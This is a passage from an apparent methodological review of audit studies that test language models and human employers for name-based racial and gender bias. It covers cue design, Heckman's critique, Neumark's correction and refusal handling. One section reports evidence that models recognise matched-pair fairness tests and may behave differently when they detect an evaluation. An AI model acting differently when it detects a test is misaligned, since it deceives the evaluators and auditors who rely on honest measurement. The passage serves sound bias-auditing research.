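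Adding details to a description only partly helps. Dafoe and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment about a welfare applicant named either Emily or Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker, respondents' beliefs about the two women's work experience and criminal records became more alike. But respondents' estimates of how likely the applicant was to have grown up poor, or to have another child soon, still differed by name.

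A résumé leaves the reader little to guess about an applicant's degree or last job, but it doesn't include information about the applicant's parents. Researchers can add such details, but with too many the applicant stops being believable.

The most effective design in the nuclear experiment used a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed democratic. A gunman shot the president, who either survived or died, and the death led to a coup. Readers then had less reason to connect the country's form of government with its wealth or religion. Dafoe and colleagues find it hard to imagine a similar story in which chance decides someone's race.

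### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the usual test of whether race caused worse treatment is to ask how the person would have fared if "their race and only their race" had been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no such comparison exists. Kohler-Hausmann defends the view that race is a position in society that slavery, segregation and law created, rather than a trait like having freckles, and that it affects what the other facts about a person mean.

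Giving a Black and a white applicant identical résumés does not make them look the same to an employer. Suppose both résumés list the same high school diploma. Schools in Black neighbourhoods have been worse on average because of segregation and neglect, so the employer may take the Black applicant's diploma as weaker evidence of ability. If the researcher instead names a mostly white school, the employer may suspect affirmative action. An integrated school would be unusual in many cities.

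Kohler-Hausmann argues that audits are still evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve equal treatment whatever their race. The experiment relies on that moral judgement but cannot establish it. If a man and a woman with identical résumés both wear a skirt to an interview and the employer rejects the man, people can still disagree about whether this was sex discrimination, even though the clothes were the same.

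Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, replies that audits never try to change anyone's race. They change a signal of it. In the simplest version, race (C) influences the name (S), and the name influences the employer's decision (Y):

C → S → Y.

The researcher sets S to a name that the applicant could plausibly have had if C had been different, and checks whether Y changes. Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but could change the evidence of authenticity that buyers see. Weinberger accepts that such a test cannot explain what race is or why racial discrimination is wrong. It can still detect unequal treatment, and a claim of discrimination would be much weaker if the applicant would have fared no better as a member of another race.

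A related proposal treats the employer's perception of race as the cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that perceiving someone's race is not separate from perceiving everything else about them. They cite research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. If ideas about class are part of what people perceive when they perceive race, a researcher who adjusts for class removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

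This disagreement affects how to describe an audit's result, but not the result itself. An evaluator that rejects Lakisha because the name suggests poverty has still treated a Black applicant worse than a white one with the same résumé, so an audit of racial disparities should count that rejection. Testing whether the evaluator would treat a white applicant from a poor family the same way requires a further comparison, using Black and white names that suggest similar backgrounds.

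In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) audit the advice that GPT-4 and other models give about named people. They say they measure the effect of names, not race, and that the gaps they found may amount to "disparate impact", a legal term for a practice that does not depend on race but harms one racial group more without good reason.

### Names as tokens

Names can affect language models in a way that they don't affect human readers. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. The model also has fewer examples of a rare name to learn from in its training text. Both the number of tokens in a name and its frequency in the training text vary with race, so a model that simply handled rare names differently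 could appear to have a racial bias.

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. They first confirmed that, in a list of 5,748 first names, white names and male names were more often single tokens. They then chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens. They inserted these names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer doesn't depend on who is involved.

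The researchers mainly tested BERT, a small language model by current standards. For each name, they counted how often a wrong answer containing a particular word misled the model. With the name Nichelle, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it 183 times out of 5,457. They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of the mistakes each name led to.

If the model treated two groups of names alike, guesses about which group a name belonged to, based on its profile, would be right about half the time. For most pairs of groups, An and Rudinger could tell almost every time. Profiles differed between Black and white women's names even when all the names were single tokens, and between one-token and three-token names of Black women, so race and token length each mattered when the other was held constant. RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other early models, showed the same tendency less strongly.

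The experiment shows that the model responded differently to the groups, but not that its responses would lead to anyone losing out on a job. An and Rudinger did not hold name frequency constant, so some of the apparent effect of token length could come from how rare the names were. Results from models of this generation are also weak evidence of how large the effect is in current ones.

A name can also bring a particular person to mind. Salinas and colleagues chose the 40 first names that Gaddis's respondents had identified most reliably, and gave the Black names the surname Washington and the white names the surname Becker. They left out Denzel to avoid naming an applicant after the actor Denzel Washington. They found that the gaps did not come from a few unusual first names. But varying the first names can't rule out an effect of the surnames, because each group had only one.

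### Pronouns, statements and colleges

Researchers can signal a group without using a name, but each alternative brings its own confounds.

| Cue | What it can signal | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| First name and surname | Race and gender | Apparent class, age and immigrant background; frequency and token length |
| Pronouns and titles | Gender | Marital status, if the title is "Mrs."; apparent political views, if applicants list their own pronouns |
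| Stated identity ("I am a woman") | Almost any group | The apparent reason for mentioning it; whether the model answers normally |
| College | Race or gender, through a historically Black college or a women's college | Selectivity, location and quality of education |

Pronouns are the cleanest cue for gender when they occur naturally, as in a reference letter that says "she". They cannot signal race.

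Stating a person's identity outright leaves no doubt about their group, and it works for groups that names rarely reveal, such as disabled people. But few applicants write "I am a woman" on a résumé, so a reader may wonder why the statement is there. Such statements can also trigger behaviour that developers trained into the model. Salinas and colleagues report that GPT-4, when told a person's race, often refused to answer or gave a reply that ignored the rest of the prompt. A test based on explicit statements could therefore find no bias in a model that still reacts to names.

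A college is the hardest cue to interpret because it is also a qualification. If a model prefers a graduate of a large state university to a graduate of a historically Black college, it may be reacting to race or to a difference in the colleges' admission standards.

### Choosing names and checking them

*Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, describes a procedure that deals with several of these problems, which they used in their audit of teaching applications. They drew 100,000 real first names and surnames from North Carolina's voter records. They used an OpenAI model to convert each name into a list of numbers, then trained a statistical model to predict the person's race and gender from those numbers. For each of eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men), they ranked the names by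 predicted probability, dropped repeated first names and kept the top twenty pairs.

Using real pairs of first names and surnames avoids implausible combinations, such as a first name from one Asian ethnicity with a surname from another, but it doesn't remove the class signal. Picking the most distinctive names may even strengthen that signal, as the New York data suggest.

To make the rest of each application fit the new name, the researchers also changed pronouns and titles, removed mentions of husbands, wives and the applicant's ethnicity, and replaced the real college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. A statistical model could still predict the original applicant's race and gender about as well from the edited text as from the unedited text. Other clues in the application may therefore conflict with the new name, which could weaken the name's effect.

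They then ran a manipulation check, which tests whether the evaluator reads the cue as the researcher intended. They gave each of 11 language models the edited applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. Most of the models usually gave the intended answer. Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B sometimes refused or wrote something unusable, but when they did name a race and gender, their answers closely matched the intended ones. The check shows that a model can identify the group when asked, but not that it does so when rating a teacher.

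Using twenty names per group also makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them. A mixed-effects model, which estimates group differences while allowing each name its own effect, makes this explicit:

rating = α + β × group + u_name + error.

Here β is the gap between the groups, and u_name is the amount by which one name scores above or below its group's average. If the standard deviation of u_name is σ and each group has k names, the standard error of the gap cannot fall below σ√(2/k), however many documents the researcher sends. If σ is 2 percentage points and each group has two names, the standard error is at least 2 points, so the audit could easily miss a 3-point gap. With twenty names per group, the minimum is about 0.6 points.

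Gaebler and colleagues fitted a model of this kind and found that individual names had small effects and that the estimated gaps between groups hardly changed. This is good evidence that a few odd names did not produce their results. But a mixed-effects model can only detect differences between names within a group. If all twenty Black names suggest a poorer family than the white names do, or are split into more tokens, β will include the effect of that difference.

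Researchers can deal with these differences by matching Black and white names that have the same number of tokens and are about equally common in a large body of text. They have to recount the tokens for each model because tokenizers differ. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2. They can also match on class by choosing names of people whose mothers have similar levels of education.

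Matching names on class can weaken the racial signal, because people often don't recognise the names that educated Black mothers choose as Black. If a model treats Jabari better than DaQuan, it may be responding to class, or it may associate Jabari less strongly with being Black. Researchers can test for this by asking the model for the likely race of a person with each name, and for their family income, age and birthplace as placebo tests.

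## Can identical documents still give a false finding?

Even when a name conveys race and nothing else, an audit that records only yes-or-no decisions can mislead. In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that two groups with identical résumés and the same average ability can get different callback rates if employers think one group varies more in qualities the résumé leaves out.

### A threshold and a guess

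Suppose a résumé shows visible quality x, such as degrees and experience, but nothing about other qualities, such as punctuality, which add an amount u. The employer says yes if x + u is above a threshold c. In both groups u averages zero and follows a bell curve, but its standard deviation, or spread, is σ_g for group g. Write d = x − c for how far the visible quality lies above the threshold. The employer says yes when u is greater than −d, and because the bell curve is symmetric,

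P(yes) = P(u > −d) = Φ(d/σ_g),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Give group A a spread of 1 and group B a spread of 1.25, and let the employer apply the same threshold to both.

| Visible quality, d | Yes to A | Yes to B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 5.5% | −3.2 points |
| −1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | −5.3 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| +1 | 84.1% | 78.8% | +5.3 points |
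| +2 | 97.7% | 94.5% | +3.2 points |

When hidden qualities vary more in group B than in group A, a weak applicant from B is more likely to have the unusually good hidden qualities needed to pass. An auditor who sent only weak résumés would report discrimination against A. A strong applicant fails only if the hidden qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in B, so an auditor who sent only strong résumés would report discrimination against B.

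A difference in spread can also hide real discrimination. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) gives an example in which Black applicants face a threshold 0.25 higher than white applicants and have a spread of 1.5, compared with 1 for white applicants. If the researcher sets visible quality half a unit below the white threshold, both groups succeed 30.9% of the time, and the audit finds no discrimination.

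Heckman used this argument against in-person audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver. In Washington, 46 employers offered the job only to the white tester and 14 only to the Black tester. He said such disparities might come entirely from the level of tester quality the researchers had chosen, which they rarely reported. The argument shows only that this is possible.

The bell curve also needs explaining in a correspondence audit, because every employer sees the same document and none sees the hidden qualities. Neumark points out that employers should then all make the same decision. He suggests that their decisions differ because the hidden qualities matter more at some firms than at others, or because employers guess at them with random error.

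The audit still correctly estimates the name's effect on these documents, but it is a mistake to read that estimate as a penalty the group faces at every level of quality. Neumark calls the effect of spread an artefact of sending applicants from a narrow band of quality, and doubts that it carries over to real hiring. In the model, though, this effect vanishes across a varied pool only if the average applicant is at the threshold. If visible quality follows a bell curve centred on d = −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the employer says yes to 24.0% of A and 26.6% of B, so about half of the 5.3-point gap remains.

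### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of varying quality and measure how much each group gains from better qualifications. The more a group varies in qualities the résumé doesn't show, the less a given improvement in visible quality changes its chances.

The method uses a probit, a regression that adds up an applicant's characteristics and converts the total into a probability with Φ. Neumark's version, a heteroskedastic probit, lets the spread differ by group:

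P(yes) = Φ[(βx + γB − c)/σ].

Here B is 1 for Black-named applicants and 0 for white-named ones, β is the weight on visible quality, and γ is the penalty or bonus for the group itself. The spread σ is set to 1 for white-named applicants and estimated for Black-named ones.

Applying the inverse of Φ to the figures in the table above turns group A's 15.9% and 84.1% into −1 and +1, and group B's 21.2% and 78.8% into −0.8 and +0.8. The same improvement in visible quality therefore moved A by 2 and B by 1.6. If quality counts equally for both groups, B's spread must be 2/1.6 = 1.25 times A's. Multiplying B's values by 1.25 gives −1 and +1, the same as A's, so γ is zero.

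Suppose the employer also marks every B applicant down by half a unit. The callback rates for B fall to 11.5% and 65.5%, which convert to −1.2 and +0.4. The difference is still 1.6, so the estimated spread is still 1.25. Multiplying by 1.25 gives −1.5 and +0.5. Both are half a unit below A's values, so the method recovers the penalty.

Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés had helped white names much more than Black ones. A standard probit gives a callback gap of 3.0 percentage points. With the correction, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants is estimated to have lowered their callback rate by 8.6 points, while a wider spread among them raised it by 6.2. Adding neighbourhood characteristics changes these estimates to 7.0 and 4.5 points.

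The correction raises the standard error from 0.6 points to about 4, so the 95% confidence interval around the 7.0-point estimate just includes zero. The data are also consistent with equal spreads. The re-analysis therefore gives no reason to think that the original study overstated discrimination, but it is weak evidence that the true penalty was twice as large.

### When qualifications count differently

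The correction assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. Suppose the spreads are equal, but the employer gives B applicants only 80% of the credit for being above the threshold and 80% of the blame for being below it. Their chance of a yes is then Φ(0.8d), which gives the same percentages as the table. Neumark's method would report a wider spread and no discrimination, even though the employer was giving strong B applicants less credit for the same record.

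Varying several qualifications partly tests the assumption that only the spread differs. If the assumption holds, every qualification should lose the same fraction of its effect in the group with the wider spread. If experience counted for less in that group but honours counted for more, that would contradict the assumption. However, an employer who gives every qualification on a B résumé 20% less weight would still pass the test, and Neumark acknowledges that passing does not prove the assumption.

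Neumark also simulated what happens when the assumption is false. With no group penalty, the estimates still centred on zero. With a real penalty, and quality counting more for white applicants, the method mostly overestimated the penalty but kept its sign. The threshold in these simulations equalled the average hidden quality, and Neumark warns that the results are less clear-cut when the two differ.

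Neumark's model also assumes that employers always prefer better-qualified applicants, but some avoid people who seem overqualified. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (2020), which reports field experiments on investors, adjusts the model to relax this assumption.

### Ten studies re-analysed

The correction doesn't work on most audits because the researchers made all the applicants equally qualified. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) found ten studies with enough variation, six on jobs and four on rental housing. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative number means the named group did worse.

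| Market and group | Standard estimate | Corrected estimate | Group's spread relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Jobs: Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Jobs: Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Jobs: Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Jobs: Malay rather than Chinese applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
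| Housing: Moroccan names, Spain | −13.3 (1.4) | −13.6 (1.8) | 0.91 |
| Housing: Black names, United States | −9.0 (1.9) | −9.2 (1.9) | 1.08 |

All 13 job-market estimates showed discrimination before the correction, and six still did afterwards, one of them only at the 10% level. All seven housing estimates remained statistically significant, and most changed little. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, which an inquiry can convey, while an employer cares about many things that a résumé leaves out.

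The evidence doesn't show that seven of the 13 job-market findings were false. Of those seven estimates, four changed sign and one halved, but the Pakistani and Greek estimates from Canada stayed the same size or grew, and lost significance only because they became less precise. The 13 estimates also aren't independent, since six come from the same Canadian study.

The Malaysian result is hard to accept as it stands. A ratio of 0.11 means that hidden qualities vary nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay ones. It seems at least as likely that employers gave Malay applicants more credit for good qualifications, which would violate the assumption behind the correction.

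The correction also requires applications that vary in qualifications employers respond to. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, compared men aged 64 to 66 with men aged 29 to 31. For retail sales jobs, employers called back 14.7% of the older men and 20.9% of the younger ones. The correction reduced the estimated penalty from 4.4 percentage points to 0.5, and the researchers conclude that the evidence of discrimination disappears. But the skills they had varied hardly predicted callbacks in retail, so the correction had little information to use. With a standard error of 3.9 points, the true penalty could still be larger than 4.4 points. For security guards, the correction raised the estimated penalty from 2.8 points to 5.8.

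### Does the critique apply to language models?

Heckman, Siegelman and Neumark wrote about employers, so applying their model to AI evaluators is an inference. Their model requires a source of spread in the evaluations, and repeated runs provide little. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each of 172,800 freelancer-project pairings three times, and only 2.5% of the pairings got different scores. The spread would have to come mostly from differences between documents. For example, an AI evaluator might treat missing information favorably in some résumés and unfavorably in others, and this treatment might vary more under one group's names.

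GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of the applications in Gao and colleagues' audit, so most candidates were well above its threshold. In the threshold model, a spread only about a tenth wider for Black-named candidates would be enough to produce the whole 2.12-point gap. It would also reverse the gap among candidates weak enough to be rejected more than half the time. This calculation doesn't show that the gap arose that way, but auditors could test for the reversal.

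Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on spread in *Bias in the Tails*. They gave four language models résumés under names from eight race and gender groups, and asked for summaries that left the name out. Two LLM judges then rated the applicants' fit for a job from 1 to 10. Average ratings differed by group when the judges read the résumés, but GPT-4o-mini's average ratings showed no significant difference when the judges read only the summary sentence that evaluated the applicant.

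However, the ratings of individual applicants became less stable. The share of résumés whose highest and lowest ratings across the eight names differed by at least 2 points rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and from 8.1% to 20.6% with Gemma. Most of the unstable cases seem to have been unstable even without a change of name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the wording of the evaluation, rerunning the same name also changed it greatly.

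The critique applies only if ratings vary more for one group than for the others. Such a group would get both the highest and the lowest rating unusually often, and Nghiem and colleagues found no group that did. The instability appears to affect all the groups, which makes individual decisions arbitrary but wouldn't produce a false gap between groups.

There is more direct evidence that models can weigh qualifications differently. Hoffmann and colleagues built 10,800 profiles from every combination of skills, experience, price, reputation and other details, under European male, European female or Arabic male names. Gemini scored each profile against 16 project descriptions on a 10-point scale. On average, the names changed the scores by 0.002 points or less.

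The average hid small differences that depended on the rest of the profile. When both were ideal candidates, a man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than a man with a European name. Too little experience lowered his score by 0.071 points less than it lowered the other man's, which more than offset that gap. Having no reputation on the platform lowered his score by 0.068 points more. Because one effect was smaller for him and the other larger, a difference in spread alone can't explain the pattern, and Neumark's assumption fails for this model. The failure is small relative to the scores' standard deviation of 1.3 points.

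*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also found that the effect of a name varied with the résumé and the model. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. One version of Claude rated a well-qualified résumé higher with a male or female name than with no name. These are effects of having a name at all, not gaps between groups. The two résumés, labelled "Fraud" and "HR", also probably differed in more than quality.

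### Scores instead of decisions

Asking for a numeric score instead of a yes-or-no decision avoids the threshold. Neumark notes that discrimination is easier to identify when the outcome is continuous, such as a price quote. If the part of quality that the documents don't show averages zero for both groups, it drops out of the difference in average scores, however widely it varies. Gaebler and colleagues compared average ratings in their audit of teaching applications.

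Identical documents can still give a false finding if the scale has a ceiling and the judge's scores vary more for one group than the other. Suppose that, without a ceiling, a judge's scores for a set of excellent answers would average 10 for both groups, with a spread of 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B. If the scale stops at 10, half of each group's scores hit the ceiling, while the rest pull the average down, and they pull it down further for B because its scores are more spread out. The recorded averages are 9.60 for A and 9.50 for B, a false gap of 0.1 points. Hoffmann and colleagues' scores ran from 3 to 9 on a 10-point scale, so a ceiling probably had little effect on them.

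Coarse scales can hide differences altogether. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models the same résumés and asked for different kinds of verdict. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score out of 100 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. An audit that recorded only those decisions would have missed an effect the size of three missing qualifications.

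The units of a score are also arbitrary. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore usually means yes from MiniMax-M3 and no from GPT-OSS-120B, and a 2-point gap need not mean the same thing in both. Reward-model scales are even harder to compare. An auditor can make a gap easier to interpret by dividing it by the effect of a known qualification on the same model, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did when they expressed the value of a white name in years of experience.

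A threshold also returns whenever someone uses the scores to make decisions, for instance by interviewing only the top 10% of applicants. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, the share of decisions that changed with the name was highest at middling cutoffs.

### Plotting the gap against quality

Researchers can rarely tell whether their résumés are strong or weak by a human employer's standards, but they can find out with a language model by submitting the same résumé at many levels of quality. Roy and colleagues wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. This gave 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés in total. Fifteen experts checked the intended ranking and agreed with it 81% of the time on average.

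An auditor could submit each version under names from both groups, then plot the gap in decisions and the gap in scores against quality. The threshold model implies the following patterns, although no audit described above has used them together as a test.

| How the model treats group B | Gap in yes-or-no decisions | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every document down equally | Against B at every level, largest near the threshold | Constant |
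| Guesses more variably about what is missing | Favours B below the threshold and A above it | Near zero, except at the ends of the scale |
| Gives less credit for visible quality | Can look identical to the row above | Changes steadily with quality |

Collecting both scores and yes/no decisions can therefore separate explanations that decisions alone cannot. This works only if the model's scores and decisions reflect the same judgement. In Roy and colleagues' data, the best score cutoff reproduced Nemotron-3-Ultra's decisions with 98.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on yes and on no), but reproduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's with only 78.4%.

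The auditor must also check that the model detects the changes in quality. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications and asked MiniMax-M3 about each one, it detected the missing evidence only 26% of the time. So it is safer to place each version on the plot by its average score across all the names than by the number of qualifications it lists.

Roy and colleagues also added names to their résumés, comparing Indian surnames from constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but some individual scores diverged sharply after they removed qualifications. GPT-OSS-120B gave Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy 85 each on the full résumé for one technology job, but 55 and 78 after two removals. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the scores, and other cases favoured the protected group, so they are not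 evidence of caste bias. An auditor would need to test many names at each level of quality to tell whether such differences produce an overall gap between groups.

To estimate the effect on real applicants, the auditor then has to weight each point on the plot by the number of real applications of that quality. A small gap near the threshold can matter more than a larger gap among very weak candidates if most applicants are near the threshold.

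## How must the design change when the evaluator is a language model?

Correspondence audits are much easier to run on a language model than on employers. Each query starts fresh, so resending an application under another name cannot raise suspicion, and the audit wastes no hiring manager's time. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment on human employers, sent each vacancy four résumés, at most one a day, and still could not rule out that some employers had detected the study.

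An auditor can also put every name on every document. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, wrote the same 40 names on each of 12 nameless profiles for each of three tasks (hiring, consumer lending and medical triage), which made 480 applications per task. There were five names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders.

In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, the researchers paired each application with only some of the names, and the applications given Black names happened to be weaker. Even under the original instructions, they averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those given white names. In a raw comparison, one rewording appeared to bias the models against Black applicants by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

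Auditors can now have a model write the documents too, but Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a model told to change only the cue may also change how qualified the applicant seems. They first generate résumés without any identity, then add the cue in a separate step. They also recommend using models from different families to write and to judge, because a judge may give higher scores to text in its own style. Having a simple program list every word that differs between the two versions is safer still.

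### Repeated answers are not new evidence

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same application can get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. In early trials, Gaebler and colleagues found that this variation was around 0.5 points on their 5-point scale. An auditor can average it out by having the model score each application many times, but this only measures more precisely how the model scores those particular documents.

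Let τ be the standard deviation of the cue's true effect across documents, and s the standard deviation of repeated ratings of one version. With n documents and k runs of each version, the standard error of the average gap is

√[(τ² + 2s²/k) / n].

Suppose τ is 0.3 and s is 0.5. An auditor who runs 12 matched pairs 100 times each gets a standard error of 0.089 points. Spreading the same 2,400 ratings over 1,200 different pairs reduces it to 0.022. More runs of the original 12 pairs could never bring the error below 0.087, because repetition doesn't reduce τ²/n.

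The number of names, prompts and models in an audit each limits how far its results generalize. Testing more résumés with a single prompt does not show whether the results hold for other prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran describe their pooled estimates as applying only to the five models they tested. They also point out that setting the "temperature" (the amount of randomness) to zero does not make every model's answers fully repeatable.

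### Wording, context and answer format

To test whether their results depended on the prompt's exact wording, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back. For example, "teacher" became "educator" and "fit" became "suitability". Across four such versions, the gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings varied only slightly more than chance would explain. The gaps also changed modestly when the researchers left out the interview transcripts, moved the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

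Other changes to the setting have had larger effects. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that four models became biased in a realistic hiring setting, favouring Black candidates for interviews by up to 11%. An auditor who wants to know how a deployed system behaves should therefore use that system's own prompt, including any description of the company.

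The measured bias may also depend on whether the model rates people one at a time or compares them. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models favoured female names when choosing between a man and a woman, but came closer to parity when they rated each résumé alone. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for financial help under names from four racial groups. The models gave Asian claimants 0.05 points more than white claimants on a 5-point scale when rating one request at a time, but placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower when ranking several requests side by side.

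Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage but did not find it. They then reran Lukk's original materials on their own five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charity requests. It may also depend on how the judge ranks, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. An audit in one format is weak evidence about another format until someone has tested both.

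### When the model recognises the text or the test

A model's training data may include the documents used in an audit. If an auditor puts a new name on a published paper that the model has memorized, the model's evaluation may reflect the real author instead. Public test sets carry a similar risk, because later models may train on them. Newly written or unpublished texts avoid both problems.

It is harder to prevent the model from recognising the test, because matched pairs look unlike ordinary work. Employers rarely receive four applications that are identical except for the names Emily, Lakisha, Mei and Guadalupe. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it might also behave worse, because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences.

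Lukk's experiment provides suggestive evidence. When models had to divide $10,000 among claimants whose requests differed only in a name that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story, and rotated names and stories to still estimate the effect of race across many prompts. The median model now split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap, ignoring its direction, rose from $36 to $121.

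Part of that rise could be noise. The different stories make the payments vary for reasons unrelated to race, and averaging the absolute gaps turns this random variation into a positive number. Equal splits produce little of this noise because the payments barely vary.

Equal splitting may also be the right answer when the requests are otherwise identical. Lukk argues that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models rarely did it when requests differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need, such as a layoff or heavy drinking, gives a reason to pay people different amounts. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, between applications from the same racial group that differed only in hobby or in having different but similar neighbourhoods. Models tied all of these, just as they tied all the applications that differed only in race.

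Vohra and Ravikiran also measured directly whether models recognized the requests as tests. In a fresh session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. The table gives the share of requests that models described as tests of fairness or bias.

| Content of the request | Choosing from a list of purposes | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
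| One application with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications, names from one racial group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list of purposes included a fairness test, and models were evidently drawn to this option even when the request compared no racial groups, so their own descriptions of the purpose are a better guide. These descriptions suggest that models easily recognise side-by-side copies as a test, but rarely recognise disguised comparisons or single applications as one. However, the answers show only what a model can work out when asked, not whether it recognised the test while ranking the applicants.

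It is less clear that recognizing the test changes the result. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that each prompt belonged to an evaluation made them mention being tested more often and show much less bias. This is causal evidence, but it concerns how a model's own values influence its answers to a task called Donation Bet, not how it treats racial groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

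Models can also change their answers without recognizing that they are being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to continue sentences about people who had, for instance, a moustache or long hair. Prompts that mentioned gender or gave test-like instructions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss don't think awareness of evaluation is needed to explain this. Bias tests are common in training text, and a model may have learned which answers usually follow such prompts.

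Under either explanation, an auditor should make each query resemble ordinary use and include either one application or several different ones. Disguising the comparison this way reduces precision, because the applications differ in quality as well as in name. Vohra and Ravikiran's first 150 disguised hiring comparisons, each judged by all five models, gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to +0.13 rank positions for the Black–white gap. Adding 600 more comparisons narrowed the interval to −0.04 to +0.06.

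### Refusals and unreadable answers

Audits of employers count no reply as a rejection. A language model can refuse the task, ramble or return a rating in a format that the auditor's software cannot read. If this happens more often for one group, dropping these answers can create or hide a gap between groups.

Most of the 11 models that Gaebler and colleagues tested gave unreadable answers less than 2% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B did so 25.7% of the time. Its rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian names and 1.5 points higher for Black names than for white names, and 1.5 points higher for women than for men.

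Suppose a model would accept 500 of 1,000 applications whether they carried white or Asian names, but it gives unreadable answers for 200 of the copies with white names and 260 of those with Asian names. If it would have rejected all of those applicants, dropping them gives acceptance rates of 62.5% (500/800) for white names and 67.6% (500/740) for Asian names, a false 5-point advantage for Asian applicants.

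If the model would instead have accepted them, only 300 white-named and 240 Asian-named copies get a readable yes. An employer who skips unreadable answers would then advance 30% of the white-named applicants and 24% of the Asian-named ones. Applicants would face this gap even though it doesn't come from the model's judgement of them.

Auditors should treat the rate of unreadable answers as a result and compare it between groups. They can then calculate the acceptance gap twice, counting every unreadable answer first as a no and then as a yes. When unreadable answers are rare, the two figures will be nearly equal.

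### The noise floor

Some of a language model's judgments change with almost any edit to the text, including a change of name. The noise floor is how much judgments change under edits that carry no group information. If replacing a white name with a Black one reverses 6% of decisions, and replacing one white name with another reverses 5.5%, nearly all the reversals come from this instability.

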